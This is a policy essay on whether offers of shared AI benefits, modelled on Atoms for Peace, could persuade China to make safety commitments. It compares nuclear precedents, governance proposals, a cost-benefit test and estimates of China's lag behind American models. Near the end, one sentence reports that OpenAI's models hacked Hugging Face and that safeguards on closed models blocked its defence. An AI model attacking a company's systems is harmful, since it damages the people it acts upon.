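# Do offers of shared AI benefits appeal to China?

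## What did Atoms for Peace offer, and who has proposed the same for AI?

Atoms for Peace was the American policy of giving other countries civilian nuclear technology on condition that they did not use it for weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower announced it at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, and the institutions that grew from it still govern nuclear trade. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed a similar exchange for AI, in which states that accept limits on dangerous systems would receive some of the technology's benefits. Such an offer is an inducement, meaning something a state gets in return for a commitment it would not otherwise make.

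China is an awkward recipient for such an offer because it is a near-peer, a state close enough to the leader in a technology to build it without the leader's help. It already trains its own frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. China is also hard to leave out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and concludes that the treaty it recommends would need both the United States and China as parties to be effective.

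### The nuclear bargain

The Baruch Plan of 1946, Washington's first plan for nuclear technology, required much more of other states than Eisenhower's proposal did. Nations would have surrendered the technology to an international body with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, attributes the refusal to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested their own bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up.

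Eisenhower's speech asked less of countries than earlier proposals had, because none had to disarm first. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would put the material to use in farming, medicine and electricity generation, particularly in regions short of power.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 with two duties, which Belfield (2025) quotes from Article II of its statute in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. In those years, governments accepted inspections as a condition of receiving a reactor or its fuel, and a government that built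 everything itself had no obligations to the agency. Even for governments that received help, Belfield notes, the early rules applied only to research reactors and small power reactors.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and in force from 1970, turned this conditional aid into a general exchange. A state without nuclear weapons promises never to acquire them and accepts IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material, including material it produced itself. In return, the treaty recognises that state's right to civilian nuclear energy, and parties able to help promise to do so. The states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them and to negotiate towards disarmament.

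Membership of the second group depended on a date. The treaty counts as a nuclear-weapon state any country that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which takes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, whose first test was in October 1964. None of the five had to renounce anything it already possessed, and none needed the civilian technology on offer as a reason to sign. China was on the supplying side of the treaty's ledger for more than two decades before it joined in 1992. (By then it had also lost Soviet help with its own programme and negotiated a "123 agreement" with Washington, the agreement US law requires before significant civil nuclear trade with another country.)

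The NPT contains two bargains. In the first, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for technology. The second is an understanding among countries that already had the weapons, and sharing technology played almost no part in it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a gain in stopping more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share some idea of what stability would mean and what they would gain from restraint. An AI proposal modeled on the first bargain therefore has a precedent for dealing with most countries, but hardly any for dealing with China.

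### What there is to share

The giving side of such an exchange is usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits". That definition includes unconditional gifts, but the focus here is on sharing as a reward for joining an agreement.

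They distinguish three forms, which correspond to stages in making an AI product. One is sharing resources, meaning data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods and, above all, compute. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. A state can share it through remote access, which lets customers use chips in another country's data centre over the network without owning or importing them. Sharing resources also includes much of what diplomats call capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and models to use AI.

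The second form is access to finished systems. A company can let foreigners use a model through its own servers, where it can monitor their use and cut them off. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and which nobody can recall afterwards. Even server access lets users copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the stronger one's outputs. The third form is money, taken from company profits or tax revenue and paid out as cash, as shares in AI companies or through a global development fund.

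Dennis and colleagues also find three motives for sharing benefits. Some advocates want faster growth in poor countries. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves instead of depending on foreign suppliers. The third motive is geopolitical, and it is the only one that makes benefit sharing an inducement. A state with advanced AI can make access conditional on a safety commitment, which is a promise to test, limit, report on or withhold AI systems because of the risks they pose. Dennis and colleagues cite Atoms for Peace as a model for this approach.

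China falls into two of the report's categories. The first two motives concern low- and middle-income countries, which the report defines as those with a national income of up to $14,005 per person in 2023, and China was below that limit. But the report also names China and the United States as the two main "frontier AI states" as of January 2025. It mostly discusses how such states might provide benefits to others to win partners and markets.

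### Four proposals and a variant

The proposal closest to Eisenhower's is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who formerly worked at OpenAI. Member states would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Second, those that stand to gain most from AI would share the gains, especially with members in the Global South. Third, all members would act together, chiefly through export controls, to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Export controls are government rules that forbid selling listed technology to listed countries or buyers, or require a licence to do so. The benefits offered are subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, capacity-building and cash.

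O'Keefe treats China as a rival donor, an outsider and a possible later member, but not as a recipient. As a rival donor, China could offer technological aid on looser terms, which the package would have to beat. It is an outsider because the design depends on the power of the United States and its allies to keep advanced chips from non-members. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how the United States was already using that power against China, tightening controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from October 2022. O'Keefe concedes that if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, the scheme would be badly weakened unless China joined. The reason to admit it would then be to prevent the damage it could do from outside. None of the proposed benefits was chosen with China in mind, and a country with its own frontier laboratories seems unlikely to change course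 for a discount on someone else's model.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme based on trade. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization checks how states oversee their airlines. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell chips to those states. States would commit to regulating civilian AI to an agreed minimum standard, and in return would keep their access to markets. The organization or a sister body would also spread safe AI technology, but this benefit sharing is secondary to the threat of exclusion. The paper also suggests making enforcement a condition of certification, so that states would have to organize collectively to avoid punishing a violator, rather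 than to punish one.

This offer has benefits for a country with a strong AI industry, which would police its own companies through its own regulator and could design that regulator to protect industrial secrets. Under the scheme, China could be either a certified market or a jurisdiction that others shut out. Scholefield and colleagues think China would be most valuable as a member, because if leading states such as the United States and China both adopted the rule, third countries would have a strong incentive to follow. It is less clear what would induce China itself to join, because its trade is so large that states refusing its goods would also hurt themselves.

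Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them, much as Gavi buys vaccines for poor countries. Its primary purpose would be to serve societies that commercial AI neglects. Ho and colleagues also suggest, as a more speculative idea, that membership and access to the Collaborative's technology could reward countries for joining a governance regime, for instance by passing stricter regulation or restricting military AI. They warn that access alone may do little for countries without the infrastructure to use it, and that powerful general-purpose systems are hard to distribute without also spreading their dangerous uses.

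That paper mentions China in a different context, as the target of American, Japanese and Dutch controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The Collaborative would work for underserved societies, which cannot train frontier models. But other powers would want a commitment to restrict military AI from China more than from almost any other country, so few of the countries attracted by the reward could make a valuable promise in return.

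*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most demanding proposal of the four. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for systems that match or exceed people at most work.) One secure international facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatories would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times that limit. In return, all signatories would share the consortium's scientific and medical discoveries, and later also the profits from general systems. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

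Unusually, Hausenloy and colleagues include China among the possible founders. They name it with the United States as a powerful state that could champion the project, and they suggest Singapore as a site partly because it is on good terms with both. But their main inducement is influence and a share of the proceeds for states that "would otherwise be sidelined in a technology race", which does not describe a state powerful enough to champion the project. China would give up an existing industry for a share in a common one, and Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. Their plan is structured much more like the Baruch Plan than Atoms for Peace, and the Baruch Plan failed to win over the Soviet Union, which was soon to build its own bomb.

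Belfield's variant pairs an International AI Agency, which would have the IAEA's double duty, with a Secure Chips Agreement under which only states that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. Even a near-peer with excellent laboratories might lack these chips and want them. Belfield points out that their supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use items that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have one to three. The offer would lose its value if the country became able to make equivalents at home, which could happen within the life of a treaty.

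### Benefits and power

Scholefield and colleagues mention the limit of the whole approach in passing when they write that sharing resources and technology could draw in states that are *not* at the forefront of AI. For states at the forefront, they mention only a benefit that Dennis and colleagues had suggested, which is that the giver could gain a larger share of the world market.

Dennis and colleagues do consider sharing with a competitor. They suggest that if the United States reached an extremely dominant position, it might offer rivals restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect this to be politically harder and riskier than sharing with anyone else. One reason is that, in a theoretical model they cite by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, giving technology to a state that trails in a race narrows the gap,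 and a state that sees a better chance of winning may compete harder or enter a race it would have stayed out of.

Michel Justen's blog post *Sharing the AI Windfall* separates benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, while power sharing shifts it by giving the receiver something that significantly strengthens it, such as the parameters of the best models, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the most advanced systems are developed and used. Justen admits that the line is blurred, since a very large payment that the giver can never take back begins to look like power. A role in AI governance counts as a benefit if it lets the receiver get information and express its views, for example by working with other countries' safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and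 study their risks). It counts as power if it gives the receiver real influence over decisions.

Justen considers a case in which Washington thinks it imperative that China stop developing extremely advanced AI, and offers benefits in exchange. He argues that Beijing would have reason to refuse, because it would be giving up its own means of keeping pace. The United States would still control the technology and would be growing stronger with it, so it could later break the agreement with few consequences, leaving China with nothing in return for what it gave up. At a time of high tension, Justen adds, China might even attack American data centres before the US lead became decisive. He concludes that a commitment of this size may need credible power sharing.

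The ordinary benefits that are safest to give are also the easiest to withdraw, which weakens the offer. Justen recommends access through a company's servers, perhaps to models one to three generations behind the best, because the United States could end it at any time. He notes that a revocable benefit needs more credibility behind it to be worth anything. Access can vanish quickly, as it did in 2026 after a US government letter required a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody, and foreigners regained the more widely used one only on 1 July. China's policy of self-reliance aims to avoid this exposure by mastering key technologies at home, so that no foreign state can cut them off.

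Justen suggests fixes, including treaties, outside inspection, and an exchange in small, reversible steps in which China would halt a programme without dismantling it. He does not think they would hold once one side expected a decisive advantage. He also argues that a state expecting a large reward for slowing down, particularly a near-peer, has a reason to speed up first so that it has more to trade.

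This reasoning is hypothetical, written from Washington's side, and assumes the most demanding request, that China stop. Most safety commitments ask for much less. China could promise to test models before release, or to report serious accidents, and still keep its programme and its bargaining position. Benefits that could never persuade it to stop might still persuade it to make one of these promises. Chips for safety, a deal in which the United States eases export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, could be a smaller bargain of this kind. But enough advanced chips would shift the balance of power between the two countries, which is already power sharing by Justen's definition.

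## When does an offer move a country that can build the technology itself?

A government that receives an offer such as chips for safety can say no and keep what it has. The offer has to beat that alternative by enough to pay for whatever the other side wants in return. On a simple test, a country should accept when

p × (V − A) > C + D

V is the value of what the other side offers, and A is the value of what the country would have anyway, from its own industry or another supplier. The country receives the gain, V − A, only if the other side keeps its promise, which has probability p. C is the burden of the commitment, such as slower development or foreign inspectors in a company's laboratory. D is the disadvantage of becoming dependent on a supplier that could later cut the country off. The country bears C and D even if the other side breaks its promise, so p reduces only the gain.

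### Three worked cases

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. They use an arbitrary scale on which every offer is worth 100.

| Case | p | V − A | p × (V − A) | C + D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state without the technology | 0.8 | 100 − 10 | 72 | 20 + 5 = 25 | Accepts |
| A near-peer offered what it already makes | 0.4 | 100 − 85 | 6 | 60 + 15 = 75 | Refuses |
| A near-peer offered something scarce for a narrow commitment | 0.9 | 100 − 30 | 63 | 40 + 15 = 55 | Accepts |
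| The same scarce offer, trusted less | 0.7 | 100 − 30 | 49 | 40 + 15 = 55 | Refuses |

The state without the technology resembles the countries for which Eisenhower designed Atoms for Peace. It gains a lot from the offer and gives up little, because it has no programme of its own to slow down. It would accept even if it thought the supplier had only a 28% chance of keeping its word.

A near-peer would refuse an offer of something it already makes, even if it fully trusted the promise. At p = 1, the gain is 15 and the losses are 75. Asking for less would not change this, because the loss from dependence alone is as large as the gain. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could make its offers more credible by keeping smaller promises first, or by placing something valuable in escrow that it would lose if it broke its promise. Those measures raise p, but they would help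 little here because p only multiplies the gain, which is small.

Credibility matters much more when the offer is scarce. The near-peer then accepts only if p is above about 0.79, so a moderate loss of trust ends the deal. The giver could still save the deal at p = 0.7 by reducing the burden of the commitment from 40 to below 34. But the offer becomes less attractive as the near-peer's own industry improves. If that improvement raised A from 30 to 39, the near-peer would refuse the original terms even at p = 0.9.

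### Promises between rivals

Political scientists have long studied rewards as a tool of foreign policy, though less than they have studied threats. David Baldwin's *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) defines a reward by comparison with what the recipient expected to have. The two sides may disagree about this baseline. An American official may see relief from export controls as a concession, while a Chinese official who regards chip sales as ordinary trade that Washington interrupted in 2022 may see only the end of a punishment, and resent being asked for something in return.

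Baldwin also points out that a promise that works has to be paid for, whereas a threat that works costs little because nobody has to carry it out. The giver is therefore most tempted to default after the other side has complied, so a careful recipient will lower its estimate of p.

The test treats D as separate from the gain, which makes the offer look more attractive than it is. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman argued that a country's gain from trade is inseparable from its dependence on trade, because the gain is what it would lose if the trade stopped. If an offer is attractive because nobody else can match it, its withdrawal would also hurt the recipient. For the scarce offer, raising D from 15 to 24 would be enough to turn acceptance into refusal. Goods that the giver cannot take back, such as chips already delivered, both raise p and lower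 D, but a rival is most reluctant to hand over those goods.

Daniel Drezner (1999) argues in *The Trouble with Carrots* that adversaries rarely offer each other economic inducements because the exchange is hard to enforce and because a giver that expects future conflict worries about strengthening its opponent. The US offers most likely to persuade China may therefore be ones that Washington would not make.

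Beijing can also judge p from experience. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which China helped to negotiate. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspection, and in return the other powers were to lift economic sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, as the IAEA confirmed, then began to abandon them as American pressure grew. Inspectors and the backing of several great powers did not stop the United States from taking back the promised benefit within three years.

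More recently, users suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. The Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn (2026), in *When will Chinese models reach Fable's level?*, wrote that this showed how fragile access to closed commercial models was and strengthened the case for open ones. A single cut-off like this lowers p and raises D for every later offer of model access. It also lowers A for a time, but only for countries with no good substitute for what their users lost.

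Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments will prefer agreements they can leave, since their assessment of AI may change quickly. He recommends an exit clause with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built out a frontier data centre. Such a clause would reduce C for China, but it would also reduce p, because the United States could leave on the same terms. The net effect depends on which side expects to want to leave first. Finke assumes that neither side could physically stop the other's development, so the main reason to comply would be to avoid damaging their reputation.

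### Rivalry, fear, status and faction

The test counts only what the country itself gains, but rivals also care who gains more. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, modeled this as a state's own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds it. The factor k is small between friends and larger between adversaries, especially on security. In the illustration with the scarce offer, the near-peer has a net gain of 8 points. If the giver's net gain were 28, because it highly valued the commitment it obtained, the difference would be 20, and a k of 0.4 would cancel the near-peer's gain.

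Some Chinese writing implies a high k. Huang Ping (2026), in a column whose title calls AI an elimination contest that China must not be knocked out of, links the competition to China's freedom to act on its most important sovereignty questions. For a government that thinks this way, a deal that makes China richer but leaves it further behind is a loss. One columnist is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks. But the US government applies the same logic and counts anything that speeds up Chinese AI against the offer, so the set of deals that both sides would accept is smaller than the simple test suggests.

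Shared fear, by contrast, lowers C in the test. Finke expects governments that believe strongly in large-scale AI risk to care less about preserving sovereignty, and he compares this to the case of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and in the following years states accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive. C may even be negative for a government that wants a restriction for its own protection, provided that its rival accepts the same restriction.

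The giver then has little reason to provide benefits. A country can make a reciprocal safety commitment and decline the benefits attached to it, which also keeps it from depending on the giver. A near-peer may find this easier than accepting a package. Such an arrangement resembles the understanding among the nuclear powers more than the terms offered to countries without nuclear weapons. It requires both governments to fear the same thing, and a government worried about falling behind may see a proposal for mutual restraint as a way to keep it behind.

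Status is harder to compare with chips and money, but agreements do allocate it. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the membership elects the other 22. In the test, A is unusually low for such a seat, close to zero, because even a country that can build its own reactors cannot award itself a place on an international board. The seat also involves little dependence. But its value depends on how much influence comes with it, and real influence over American systems would be power sharing.

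Groups within China may also disagree about an offer, since the same import can benefit one group and threaten another. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as two simultaneous games, one with foreigners and one with the domestic groups whose consent the deal needs. In January 2026, executives and researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu publicly warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed American chip controls among other things. One analyst quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful chips. If so, the companies valued V more highly than their government did. An offer may therefore succeed by strengthening a faction that already wants the deal, or fail because the people who would benefit don't make the decision.

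### How far behind are Chinese models?

For an offer of access to American models, A is mainly the quality of China's own models. Analysts usually express the gap between the two countries' models in months. They take the best Chinese model, find when an American model first performed equally well, and count the time between the two releases. Because different models are scored on different tests, the more careful estimates put them all on one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each test a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that together best predict the scores.

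The research group Epoch AI applies this method in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, uses a similar method on its own selection of tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months* reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind after tests in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

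Then Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted it with the six-to-twelve-month lead that American leaders had found reassuring. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also said that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Others disagreed. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

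Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), calculates Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. The lag was about one and a half months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, and about five months on Epoch's index, using a preliminary score. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* also reports uneven results. Users preferred the web pages that Kimi K3 built to those of every American rival, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

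Old and public tests also make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with both models close to full marks in mathematics. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, scored 80%. Developers cannot train for a test they have never seen, so PortBench is probably the better guide to how the models would do on new work. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

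Results on hacking ability are also mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks, compared with six to ten months for the open models of early to mid-2025. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still found it far behind the frontier. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times.

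Some of the most quoted figures give the gap as a percentage difference in performance rather than in months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. The two series measure different things, and neither can be converted into time, because a few points near the top of a test can take longer to gain than many points in the middle.

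The gap between Chinese and American models is also smaller when measured backwards than when measured forwards. The backward gap is how long ago American models were as good as China's are now, and the forward gap is how long China will need to reach today's American level. scaling01 estimated that the trend for Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's staff had been using a version since February 2026, and American companies hold other models that no outsider has measured. The forward gap is a forecast that depends on trends continuing, but it is closer to what a buyer would want to know.

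Published estimates of China's lag still ranged widely in the autumn. In September, Tom's Hardware reported a Mozilla estimate in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, or about one generation of models. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The better measurements fit a lag of four to eight months in general ability, with a shorter lag for everyday coding and a longer one for the hardest tasks. Most of those measurements date from July or earlier, so they do not show whether the gap has since widened.

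A lag of this size makes A high for ordinary model access. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that Washington offer models one to three generations old, but Chinese companies already make roughly equivalent ones. V is considerably higher than A only for the newest American models, and how much higher depends on how far models advance in six months. Mowshowitz thinks more now happens in each month ("the months are denser now"). According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, so a developer six months behind has a model that can handle tasks a little over a third as long.

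## Does China see itself as a receiver or a provider of AI assistance?

Slightly old American models would have little value to China because Chinese companies already give comparable models away. Since 2023, the Chinese government has presented itself as a supplier of AI to poorer countries, so accepting AI assistance from the United States might make China look like one of the countries it says it is helping.

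### What China has promised and delivered

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In the Initiative, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and urged help for developing countries but made no specific promises. China also complained about its own treatment, opposing technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before.

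China then took the subject to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus on 1 July 2024. Basu (2026) writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that the resolution connects AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. It encourages governments to help each other but, like other Assembly resolutions of its kind, does not bind them. China and Zambia also chair a Group of Friends, made up of eighty countries and UN entities, which holds seminars on capacity-building.

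China made its first numerical pledge of AI assistance in September 2024, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in New York. The plan promised ten training and seminar programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced a broader Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose thirteen points include infrastructure, data standards and safety. Its opening lines, in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describe AI as an "international public good". DFRLab (2026), an American research group, finds that the emphasis of the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road, has similarly moved since 2023 from cables and telecom networks towards training, standards and AI diplomacy.

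Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), but on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed a founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization has its headquarters. Eight more countries, including Viet Nam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November there were 38 founding members. India's World reports that WAICO has a Council, a Secretariat and a mandate covering capacity-building, technical standards and open-source AI, and that no Western country has joined.

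The day after the signing, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made the most specific promises so far. Over five years, China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. It will also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system called MAZU. The training commitment is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the more than 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, the bloc through which they negotiate at the UN. Neither Xi nor the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of WAICO's founding agreement, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), specified a sum of money.

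Most of what China had delivered by late 2026 was institutional. A centre for the BRICS group of emerging economies opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and others work with Laos and with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to ratify it, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as still preparing for full operations. The Gansu provincial government's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* mentions two projects abroad, AI-powered clinics in Saudi Arabia and self-driving technology for Singapore's logistics industry. Both countries are rich, and these projects look like exports rather than aid.

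Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively and attended the seminars but had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions. The 38 signatures since then weaken that judgment, although signing requires little of a government. Chinese officials plan to add many more members, mostly from the Global South, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

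### Free models as foreign aid

China's largest contribution to AI in other countries probably comes from its companies. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, it gives foreign users a model they would otherwise have to rent or do without. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead on AI governance would have little traction without these models. It cites a South China Morning Post figure of nearly one billion cumulative downloads for Qwen, Alibaba's model family. That figure overstates the number of users, because one company can download a model many times, and it doesn't separate foreign downloads from Chinese ones.

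Better evidence of real use comes from the United States, which nobody thinks of as a recipient of Chinese aid. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published an investigation of three American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and in another tool that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
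- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an outside developer identified it.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Three companies are too few to show how common this is across the economy, and it is hard to measure without payments to track. But these large firms could afford American models and chose Chinese ones because they were cheap, adaptable and good enough.

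For a recipient, open weights have an advantage over the American model access described earlier because the developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy. In terms of the test, p is close to 1 and D is small, at least for the current version. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, described another advantage to the UN Security Council in September. After OpenAI's models hacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using them in its defence, so it used an open Chinese one (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

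The House chairmen believe China is trying to make other countries dependent on it. They cite a State Council directive to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with ties that are hard to break. They add that state investment funds and subsidised compute help the developers bear heavy losses, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairmen are arguing for an American alternative and for barring Chinese models from federal contract work, so they emphasise the danger. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the state-owned Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who attribute the inquiry to American fear of losing technological hegemony. Both accounts could be partly right, because a government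 can subsidise something useful to gain influence, as the United States has often done with foreign aid.

Beijing may also be reconsidering how openly it shares Chinese models. Chatham House cites Financial Times reporting that government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the Chinese name of Z.ai) whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. A restriction would damage China's claim to provide public goods. It would also mean that Beijing considered the best Chinese models valuable enough to withhold, which is hard to reconcile with wanting slightly older American ones.

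### Would an offer of access demote China?

One argument is that concern for status would lead Beijing to reject even useful American AI assistance. This argument needs four premises.

1. China presents itself to other countries as a provider of AI.
2. An offer of access in return for safety commitments would put China in the position of a receiving country, like the states that promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons.
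3. By accepting that position, China would lose standing with the countries it wants to lead.
4. The lost standing would matter more to Beijing than anything it gained.

China sees itself as a provider of AI assistance. Xi told the Shanghai conference that China "is always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI", and the initiatives he listed there support this, at least as a statement of intent.

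Whether the second holds depends on the offer. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace package would fit the description, but an ordinary commercial sale or the removal of a restriction that Beijing considers illegitimate would not. Xi's speech asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which in Chinese usage is a complaint about export controls. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests at the Washington summit in September 2026. Beijing treats access to chips as normal trade that it is owed, so it can ask for chips without casting itself as a receiver of aid.

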